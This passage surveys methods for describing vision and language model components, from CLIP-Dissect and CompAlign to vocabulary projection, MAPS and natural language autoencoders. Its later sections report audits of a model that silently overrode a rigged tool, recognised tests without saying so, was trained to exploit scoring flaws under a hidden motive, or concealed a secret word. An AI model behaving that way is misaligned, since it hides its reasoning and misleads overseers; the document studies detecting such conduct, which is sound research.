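One solution is to use CLIP to describe the images that activate a neuron, without comparing any of the model's own vectors with texts. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label a neuron in three steps:

1. CLIP measures how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large collection.
2. The model under study processes the same images, and a program records the neuron's activation on each.
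3. The program chooses the word whose fit across the images best matches the activations.

Cosine similarity worked poorly for the last step, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. The score that worked best is roughly

score(word) = log p(word | top images) − λ log p(word)

The second term lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. Suppose "object" has a probability of 0.5 on the neuron's top images and 0.4 on all images, while "violin" has 0.4 and 0.01. With λ = 1, the scores are log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 and log(0.4/0.01) = 3.7, so the neuron gets the label "violin".

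CLIP-Dissect labelled every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. In a check of 500 random neurons, the labels were a good match for 65.5% of them. Label quality depended heavily on the word list. The correct label for a neuron in the output layer is its category name, and the average similarity between the chosen and correct labels was 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.97 with a list of the category names.

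CLIP-Dissect needs one number per image, such as a neuron's activation. It can't easily label attention heads, because a head produces a whole vector for each image. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) ran ImageNet photographs through CLIP and another model. They fitted a matrix W and a constant vector b so that Wz + b came as close as possible to CLIP's vector for each photograph, where z is the other model's final representation. They could then compare Wz + b with CLIP's vector for any text.

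Self-supervised vision transformers trained only on ImageNet images could sort photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, even though they were never trained on the category names. Most models were barely better than chance at recognising digits, but most did better than CLIP at naming colours.

Researchers still use such maps. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies one to describe only the features that drive a classifier's decision, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses maps in both directions. But Moayeri and colleagues mapped only the final representation, so their map shows what information the whole model has about an image but not which head supplied it.

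### Splitting the output into contributions

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi extended the approach to individual components in 2024. Their first program, RepDecompose, splits a model's final representation into contributions. It uses the computation graph, a record of every operation the model performs on an image. Starting from the final representation, it works backwards:

- At an addition, it follows both inputs and keeps their contributions separate.
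- At a linear operation, such as averaging or merging patches, it applies the operation to each contribution separately.
- Where an operation sums over heads or tokens, it keeps the terms apart.
- At a non-linear operation, it stops and treats the output as a contribution.

Suppose a model averages two patch vectors and multiplies the result by a matrix W. Each patch vector is the sum of a vector h from an attention head and a vector m from an MLP layer. The output is then

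W(h₁ + m₁ + h₂ + m₂)/2 = W(h₁ + h₂)/2 + W(m₁ + m₂)/2

The first term on the right is the head's contribution, and the second is the MLP layer's. As in the work on CLIP, the program treats the model's rescaling of each vector as fixed. It divides constant terms equally among the contributions.

Researchers therefore don't need to derive a new formula for every design. However, RepDecompose does not split convolutional blocks into smaller parts, and Balasubramanian's team used it only for direct effects. RepDecompose can also split a head's contribution among the tokens that enter the head. By a late layer, each token may contain information from other parts of the image, so a heat map of these contributions does not show exactly which pixels mattered.

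The team analysed 65 components in each of DeiT, DINO and DINOv2: the 12 heads in each of the last five attention layers, and the last five MLP layers. They analysed 134 components in Swin and 156 in MaxViT, and combined everything earlier into one vector. The method does not label any of DeiT's 36,864 neurons.

### One map for each component

The second program, CompAlign, learns a separate linear map fᵢ for each contribution cᵢ, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image.

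A single map for all components has a weakness, because it is trained only on their sum. Suppose two heads contribute (1, t) and (1, −t), where t varies between images. Their sum is always (2, 0), so training gives no information about where the map should send the second coordinate, even though that is the only coordinate that varies in either head.

Separate maps have too much freedom. If two heads carry the same information, training could map one to zero and use only the other, and any labels for the first head would be meaningless. Balasubramanian's team therefore wanted the maps to meet two conditions:

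- **Within a component:** if a vector u is no longer than v, then fᵢ(u) is no longer than fᵢ(v). A head that mostly tracks shape should still mostly track shape after mapping.
- **Between components:** if u is no longer than v, then fᵢ(u) is no longer than fⱼ(v). The maps should not make a weak contribution look stronger than a strong one.

These conditions leave only one kind of map. If u and v have the same length, the first condition applies in both directions, so fᵢ(u) and fᵢ(v) must have the same length too. The map therefore multiplies every length by the same constant, kᵢ. Lengths also determine inner products, because

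u · v = ¼ ( |u + v|² − |u − v|² )

so the map multiplies every inner product by kᵢ². In matrix form, fᵢᵀfᵢ = kᵢ²I, which means that fᵢ is an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) combined with a uniform change of scale. Applying the second condition to the same vector under two maps shows that all the constants are equal. The published proof has a plus sign between the two squares, but the argument works with the correct minus sign.

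CompAlign doesn't enforce the conditions strictly. It minimises

L = average of [ 1 − cos( Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP ) ] + λ Σᵢ ‖ fᵢᵀfᵢ − I ‖

The first term is small when the sum of the mapped contributions points in the same direction as CLIP's vector, z_CLIP. The second term is a penalty that grows as a map becomes less orthogonal. Setting the common scale to 1 does not affect the first term, because the cosine does not depend on the length of the sum.

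The penalty cannot always reach zero. DeiT's vectors have 768 dimensions, while the shared space of a CLIP model of similar size has 512. A linear map from 768 dimensions to 512 must send some directions to zero, so it can't preserve every length. With such a CLIP model, the maps can only approximate what the theorem describes.

### How well the labels carry over

DeiT allows a fairly direct test, because its own classifier has a vector for each ImageNet category. Balasubramanian's team ran TextSpan on each component with these vectors. They then mapped the component into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the same category names. They counted how many of the ten labels from the first run also appeared in the second.

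| Method | Labels in common | Cosine distance from CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 8% | 0.23 |
| Separate maps without the penalty | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 18.5% | 0.17 |

Fewer than 20% of the labels carried over, though ten categories picked at random would match only 1% on average. Most of the improvement over a single map came from using separate maps rather than from the penalty.

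The count is strict because it ignores near misses. For one component, the classifier's list was mostly furniture and rooms, including a wardrobe, a desk and a bathtub. CompAlign's list shared three of the ten labels and added the reasonable "filing cabinet", but it also included a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and gyromitra, a kind of mushroom. Someone who saw only CompAlign's list might think the component was polysemantic.

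DINO and DINOv2, the models that most need borrowed labels, have no built-in classifier, so researchers can't run the same test on them without training one.

The team also ranked components by their relevance to a general property, such as colour or location. To score a component for location, they took CLIP's text vectors for "sea", "beach", "forest" and four similar words, and adjusted these directions to be perpendicular. They then measured the component's mapped contribution and the model's whole mapped representation along each direction. The score is the average correlation between the two across images, so a component that adds very little can score as high as one that adds a lot.

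To check the scores, the team ranked the components again by how closely each one's similarity to the texts followed that of CLIP's own image vectors. The table gives the rank correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order.

| Model | Ranking components for a property | Ranking properties for a component |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
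| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |

The check that produced these figures is partly circular. CompAlign trains the maps so that a model's whole mapped representation matches CLIP's vector. One ranking compares each component with the mapped representation and the other compares it with CLIP's vector, so the two should agree whenever training has worked. The team also calculated the scores on the same ImageNet photographs it used to train the maps. The high agreement does not show that a component ranked first for "shape" tracks shape in DINO.

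The Waterbirds test is better evidence because it measures success against the correct bird labels. For each model, the team mean-ablated the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds, then measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
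| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% |

Accuracy rose in every model, and so did the average over all four combinations of bird and background. But accuracy fell slightly on birds against their usual backgrounds. DINO's, for example, fell from 98.5% to 94.4% on water birds over water. The team reported no comparison with random components, which is a serious gap because removing random heads had also helped in some CLIP models.

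Rough scores can be good enough for this kind of edit even when individual labels are poor. For example, removing ten chosen components may still help if only seven of them track location. But a researcher who wants to know what one head does can't rely on errors averaging out across components.

The scores also helped find similar images. The team used CLIP's texts to choose components for a property, then compared images using those components' original vectors. For a handbag with a leopard print, comparing by the "pattern" components returned leopards, while comparing by the "fabric" components returned other glossy bags. This suggests that the components already differed in DINO, DeiT and Swin before any mapping. But these are selected examples, and the team adjusted the number of components for each image.

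### Properties spread over many components

Labeling each component is most useful if each has a different function. Balasubramanian's team found that many components often encode the same property, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In Swin and MaxViT, single components did not respond strongly to any property, although groups of components did.

The team found similar results when it mean-ablated the direct effects of more and more layers, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet quickly fell to zero. In the models trained on ImageNet, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated. Ablating the last four layers of MaxViT hardly changed its accuracy.

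*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports an even more uniform case in a larger DINOv2 model. A linear predictor estimated the angles of finger joints in pictures of hands from the output of one head at a time. The ten best of the 16 heads in one layer each explained 46% to 48% of the variance, and the worst explained about 40%. No head specialised in a particular joint. Labelling one head "finger joints" would be correct but would wrongly suggest that the other 15 do something else.

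Some heads do seem to have a distinct role. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes heads in DINOv2 and DINOv3 that tell apart objects of the same kind, such as two cows standing side by side. Researchers found this role by studying how the heads behave in different scenes. Comparing the heads with a list of words would probably not have revealed it, because "cow" fits both animals.

### Labels for smaller units

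CompAlign analyses nothing smaller than heads and whole MLP layers, but other researchers have labelled smaller units. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to DINOv2, CLIP, MAE (which learned by filling in missing parts of images) and a transformer trained on labelled images. They labelled the 768 outputs of the MLP in each of 12 layers, or 9,216 units per model. Each output mixes all the neurons in its MLP, so these units are more like the BERT units that misled researchers than like MLP neurons.

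In all four models, labels in early layers were mostly colours and textures, while later layers had more labels for objects, plants and animals. Early layers also had fewer distinct labels. In the first layer of the model trained on labelled images, for example, 19 units had the label "green".

Dorszewski and colleagues analysed only labels with a similarity score above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 units. A cut-off at the average keeps somewhere near half of the units in most layers, whether the labels are good or bad, so this result does not show that roughly 42% of the labels were reliable. The trend across layers is more convincing than any single label, because random mistakes would not produce the same shift from colours to objects in four models.

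A labeling method that works well on convolutional networks can do noticeably worse on transformers. *LINE* uses generated pictures to test labels for the final outputs of a vision transformer and DINOv3. CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average AUC of 0.74 on the transformer and 0.76 on DINOv3, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 on two ResNets trained on ImageNet.

LINE's own method reached 0.94 on both transformers. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the unit's activation on those pictures guides the next proposal. In one case, the first label was "pool table", but the unit responded more strongly to pictures of weightlifting. On average, about a quarter of the final concepts were missing from the fixed word lists.

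However, LINE chooses labels whose generated pictures activate the unit strongly, which is close to what the AUC measures. On ordinary photographs, the correlation between a DINOv3 unit's activation and how well its label fitted the image was only about 0.03. SigLIP measured the fit, so this check also depends on another model's vocabulary. SigLIP's errors may partly explain the low correlation, but a high AUC doesn't mean that a label predicts the unit's activations.

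*ClasSAE* (2026) avoids CLIP by training SAE features to match the category labels of images. In DINOv3, this produced features for "Siamese cat" that were active on the cat in a picture but not on the dog beside it, even though the labels applied to whole images. The feature names come from the dataset, so the method can only find features for categories already labelled in it.

### What CLIP's vocabulary leaves out

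Describing another model with CLIP's vocabulary is a problem if that model represents things that CLIP does not. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) finds such cases by searching for pairs of images whose CLIP vectors are nearly the same (cosine similarity above 0.95) but whose DINOv2 vectors are clearly different (below 0.6). A test built from these pairs covers nine kinds of difference, including orientation, number, viewpoint and the state of an object.

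If two images have almost the same CLIP vector, an accurate map from DINOv2's final representation must send them to almost the same point. The difference then disappears, and no text can describe it. CompAlign's penalty discourages shrinking the contributions of single components, so part of the difference may survive in them. But that part could end up in a direction unrelated to its meaning, and TextSpan would still return the nearest texts, which would be wrong labels.

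These pairs are deliberately extreme, so they don't show how often this happens. *un²CLIP* (2025) improved CLIP's results on the test by fine-tuning it, so some of the gaps come from particular versions of CLIP rather than from language. The models that beat CLIP at naming colours show that borrowed words can sometimes reveal information that CLIP's image encoder represents less well.

Other features are hard to name in a word or two. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2. For several ImageNet categories, one of the three most important features was active everywhere in the image except on the object. One such feature was active on the grass around a rabbit, but stopped being active when the researchers removed the rabbit. CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activation over the whole image, so it might well label this feature "rabbit",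 which would correctly describe the images that activate it but not where in those images it is active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) similarly warns that top images may not explain features that are not tied to one place in the image.

Fel and colleagues also found features for the borders of objects and for cues to depth, such as shadows and converging lines. Hundreds more were active only on registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. These tracked properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting and lens effects. A list of object names would miss these, but English has words for most of them, so a better list of candidate texts could help.

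Researchers can train one SAE on two models to see which features the models share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features that were active only for DINOv2, including corners, the top face of a box and the brim of a dome. Features active only for SigLIP often combined an object with its printed name. This fits *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), which found that CLIP tended to group images by object and printed text, and DINO by visual similarities such as colour.

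*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) instead required DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder to use the same features. It adds up the three models' scores for each feature, then activates the highest-scoring features in all three. When features were selected separately for each model, almost half of the features were never active for CLIP's text encoder. With shared selection, 84% were active for all three models and the rest for none.

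This makes it easy to search DINO's features with text, but it can't show whether DINO has concepts that CLIP's text encoder lacks. Because the models share the choice of active features, no feature can be active for only one of them, so their perfect agreement about which features are in use comes from the design of the SAE. The SAE has to reconstruct any feature specific to DINO from shared ones or lose it.

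A more cautious approach is to leave some units unlabelled. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, averaged the CLIP-style vectors of a neuron's top images and assigned a label only if it fit better than an empty text. They then inspected the unlabelled neurons that mattered for recognising an ox in a ResNet. Three responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared in the training photographs of oxen. CLIP-style models can recognise these things, but they were not on the list of expected concepts, so forcing a label onto each neuron would have hidden some of the most useful findings.

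*DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) keeps DINOv2's weights fixed and trains a text encoder to match its image vectors, and *dinov3.seg* (2026) uses a version for DINOv3. A dedicated text encoder removes the need to go through CLIP, but it still learns from captions, which seldom mention the brim of a dome or the space around a rabbit. The method also adds small transformer blocks to align images with texts, and their non-linear steps may mix the heads' contributions, as a non-linear projection would have done in CLIP.

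## Describing the parts of language models and other transformers

In language models, which lack a shared space of images and texts, a program can use the vocabulary instead. It ranks every token by how much a neuron directly raises that token's score. Researchers call this vocabulary projection.

### From a neuron's vector to words

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write the calculation as

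scores = W · LayerNorm(d)

where d is the vector that the neuron or feature adds, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the output matrix, which holds one vector per token. Suppose vectors have only three coordinates, and ignore the rescaling. Neuron A adds (2, 1, 0) and neuron B adds (0.1, 0, 3).

| Token | Its vector in W | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.1 |
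| March | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| piano | (−0.5, 0.2, 0) | −0.8 | −0.05 |

An explainer model given the top tokens for neuron A would probably output "months", correctly. Neuron B produces the same ranking, but its scores are close to zero because nearly all of its vector lies in the third coordinate, which affects none of these tokens. A later layer might use that coordinate for something important, but the ranking doesn't show this, because some token ranks first even when all the scores are close to zero.

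Projection measures only direct effects, so it works best in late layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that its descriptions of effects were worse in early layers and gradually improved in later ones. Projection also works poorly for features that are hard to express in tokens, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

### Describing both inputs and effects

One feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined is active in text about business and competition, and it raises the model's scores for words about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to infer from either fact alone.

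The researchers compared three kinds of evidence that an explainer model could use to describe a unit. The first was the text that activates the unit most, as in earlier surveys. The second was the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from vocabulary projection. For the third, they forced the unit to a high activation in 32 short passages and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. This third method includes effects that pass through later layers, which projection misses.

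The researchers then tested each description against the inputs that activate the unit and the unit's effects on the model's text. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the effects test, the researchers forced the unit on while the model being studied wrote text, and did the same with two random units. A judge model then picked the set of texts that matched the description, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

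In four language models, descriptions based on activating text did better on inputs, and those based on output tokens did better on effects. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence consistently beat using any single kind, by 6 to 10 points in Gemma 2, except that Transluce's method of choosing the best of many descriptions did slightly better on inputs.

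Both tests are lenient. A description that is much too broad can pass the input test if a few of its sentences activate the unit. On the test of effects, descriptions of features in MLP layers scored only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for features in the residual stream. The comparison between methods is more convincing than the absolute scores, because the same tests applied to every method.

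Output tokens can also help with features that never seem to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from SAEs for Gemma 2 and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but 9% of those in MLP layers. Each feature had about 1,600 prompts, and any activation counted as success, so the result shows that many "dead" features can be activated, but not that their descriptions are correct.

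### Using the connections between features

A model's weights also determine how its parts affect one another. In *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the units are features of transcoders, small networks that resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. Leaving aside the model's rescaling, an earlier feature with activation a contributes

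a × (d · e)

to a later one. If d is (1, 3) and e is (0.5, 1), the part in brackets is 3.5 for every input, and an activation of 2 contributes 7.

The team's first method, WeightLens, uses the fixed part to describe a feature in three steps:

1. It compares the feature's encoder vector with the model's input tokens, and keeps those that match unusually well.
2. It finds the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and adds the tokens that describe them.
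3. It runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

This method needs neither a large collection of text nor an explainer model. Its descriptions were about as good as those based on activating text, or better, but it described only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the others depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. Ordinary descriptions of these features also scored poorly, which suggests that the features themselves are hard to describe.

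A second method, CircuitLens, is for features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed, through attention heads, to a feature's activation. One Gemma feature was active on various nouns with no obvious theme. The contributing tokens included "the", "this", "former" and earlier mentions of the same thing, so the feature seems to mark something already mentioned in the text. An explainer that saw only the active nouns would probably have missed this.

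CircuitLens can also trace a feature's influence on the words that follow. One feature was active on "on" and some verbs, but it mainly led the model to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Tracing influence requires a forward and a backward pass through the model for every generated token, so it takes much more computation than projection. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also found that forcing a single transcoder feature to be active seldom changed the output much, whichever method had described the feature.

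### Naming what attention heads do

A head adds different vectors depending on which tokens it attends to, so projecting a single vector is not enough. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, instead build a table for the head with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

M = E V U

E holds the input vectors of all tokens, V is the matrix that turns an attended token's vector into the head's output, and U is the output matrix. In the product EVU, the row for "France" shows how much the head would raise each token's score if it attended to "France". If "Paris" is near the top of that row, "Cairo" is near the top of the row for "Egypt", and so on, the head maps countries to capitals. The method, MAPS, measures the share of known pairs for which this holds. It counts a head as performing an operation if the share is at least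 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with random heads.

The study tested 20 operations, such as translation and forming the past tense, in six language models. For most operations in Llama 3.1 8B, the scores computed from the attention heads' weights had correlations of 0.7 to 0.95 with what the heads did on real prompts. But for giving a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the whole prompt.

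Removing heads gave stronger evidence. When the researchers removed up to 150 heads that MAPS had linked to capitals, Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, but its accuracy on other tasks did not fall. Removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The heads for forming comparatives were less specific to their task. Removing them cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but also cut accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

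MAPS can also label heads without a list of operations. It picks the tokens that a head transforms most strongly, and GPT-4o looks for a pattern in what they map to. This produced descriptions for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including one head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". GPT-4o agreed with human judgments about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time. As with projection, MAPS did worse in early layers, where it described only 20% to 60% of heads. The labels also don't cover which tokens a head attends to, because MAPS ignores the queries and keys that determine this.

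Head Pursuit uses the head's outputs on real text instead. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that it works much like TextSpan, but its candidate texts are the tokens of the output vocabulary. On trivia questions, it picked the tokens "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February" for one head in the language model Mistral-7B, and "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton" for another.

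Basile and colleagues also used the method to find heads for a chosen concept. They ranked heads by how much of each head's output a list of related words could explain, then reversed the signs of the top heads' outputs. Reversing 32 heads chosen for toxic language reduced the number of toxic answers to 66% of its usual level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing random heads resulted in 113% and 95%.

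The method also worked on LLaVA, a model that reads images and answers in text. Reversing 16 heads chosen for colour removed nearly all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. These tests support the choice of heads for a concept the researchers named in advance, but they don't check every head's label.

### Training a model to read activations

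Researchers can also train a language model to take in a vector and write a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic without labelled examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises

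average of | h − R(z) |²

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor an error of 0.3, the share is 0.7.

This formula doesn't require z to be readable. Some early runs that trained on it directly produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be tracking at a given point in a text. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

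An NLA describes the residual stream at one layer and one token, which combines the contributions of every earlier head and neuron. Its description may mention Russian, but it doesn't identify which heads or neurons added that information. An NLA could describe every residual stream activation in a conversation without describing any of the model's individual units, so coverage in the sense used for neurons does not apply to it.

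The researchers used five tests to measure how informative the texts were. In each test, they knew something that the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training in three Claude models, sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests track progress in training but don't show that NLAs reveal anything new.

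In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so this advantage depends on the model being fairly weak at the task.

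### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when testing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's texts mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

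In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this. Other evidence also supported the NLA's hypothesis in the first case.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The NLA's texts showed such signs on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure rose when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic. These results support comparisons between tests, but the percentages themselves depend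 on an arbitrary rule, which counted an answer if any of the texts for 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. On a simulated blackmail scenario, this method found less awareness than the model had openly stated.

In another trial, AI agents had to discover the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The result depended on the layer, since NLAs trained at a later layer did not produce terms related to the hidden motive.

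### False statements that still reconstruct well

NLA texts contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. For example, an NLA text for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens. Readers can easily check a statement about the passage by looking at the passage, but they have no such check for a statement about the model's reasoning.

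Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal allows false descriptions, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If the verbalizer always wrote "silver" when the text was about gold, the reconstructor could learn to translate "silver" back into the activation for gold, and the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false.

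Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on artificial data with known contents. A separately trained reconstructor largely did not depend on the false wording, which shows that the original pair had developed a private convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs, because paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But a code like "silver" for gold would survive translation, so this check may not detect it.

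Dingeto also audited one of the NLAs available for open-weight models, made for Qwen2.5-7B. Its texts reconstructed activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, the reconstruction became noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. That figure is a lower bound, since the test often missed even a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject, and it is weak evidence that any particular detail is true.

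Bazzani and Mossing found that, after early training, their NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements briefly at the end of training made the texts considerably more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the texts vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that could fit a text, which slowed the growth of false statements in three families of open models.

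Compute is another limit. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would take 5 million. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over neighbouring tokens. Averaging helped to detect invented facts, which affect many tokens, but made it harder to recover a secret word that showed up clearly at only a few.

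### Describing features from their directions

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a model to describe an SAE feature rather than a momentary state. They add the feature's decoder vector to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while it reads a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to write the feature's description. They take the training descriptions from Neuronpedia and use a language model to filter out poor ones. The trained model can then describe a new feature from its decoder vector, without text that activates the feature.

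The measure of success was how often a judge model rated the new description as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. The table shows results for 1,000 features of the 27-billion-parameter model that were not used in training.

| Training examples | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% |

Agreement reached 80.5% on a smaller group of features with especially clear descriptions. It was much lower for smaller models and generally lower in later layers. The same describer reached 64.4% agreement on a different SAE for the same layer, so it had not simply memorised one dictionary.

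A description can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's descriptions also come from a language model looking at activating text. A describer that learned to reproduce their mistakes would score well. In some disagreements, the new description was better. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the feature is consistently most active on the word "forever", which is the description SAEVerbalizer gave. The test features had also passed the quality filter, so the results are weaker evidence about features with no clear pattern.

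### What transfers to another model

The procedures transfer most easily between models. Vocabulary projection works on any language model with an output matrix of this kind and requires no training, but a program has to repeat the calculation for every unit. The labels usually don't transfer, because neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another. Elhelo and Geva found heads for the same operations in models from different families, but had to locate them separately in each model.

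A trained describer can transfer if researchers fit an adapter, a small network that converts one model's vectors into the space that the describer can read. Meng and colleagues run the same text through both models and fit a linear map

A(x) = Wx + b

so that it turns one model's activations into the other's. A feature's direction v then becomes Wv, since A(x + v) − A(x) = Wv and the constant b cancels out. This step needs no descriptions. For features of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 27-billion-parameter describer with an adapter reached 32.8% agreement, compared with 37.6% for a describer trained on the smaller model itself. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 18.2% and 17.6%, so the adapter matched a describer that was poor to begin with.

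These three models belong to one family and share a tokenizer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) fits an adapter for each model and layer, and reports results close to those of models trained to describe their own activations, including across families. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, go further and fit a common space for several models. A new model then needs only one pair of linear maps, trained on unlabelled text, to use SAE features and an NLA made for other models. Here the labels can transfer too, because they are attached to directions in the common space rather than to one model's neurons.

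| Method | What researchers can reuse | What each new model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | The procedure | A calculation for every unit |
| MAPS | The procedure and lists of word pairs | A calculation for every head |
| WeightLens | The procedure | A transcoder for each layer, then new descriptions |
| SAEVerbalizer | The trained describer | An SAE and an adapter |
| NLA | The training method | A new verbalizer and reconstructor, or an adapter |
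| Common space | The describer and labelled shared features | One pair of linear maps |

Adapters can lose or mislabel distinctions that only one of the two models makes, as CompAlign's maps into CLIP's space can. Transfer is easier between fine-tuned versions of a single model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer in this case, though they did not study it carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most versions.

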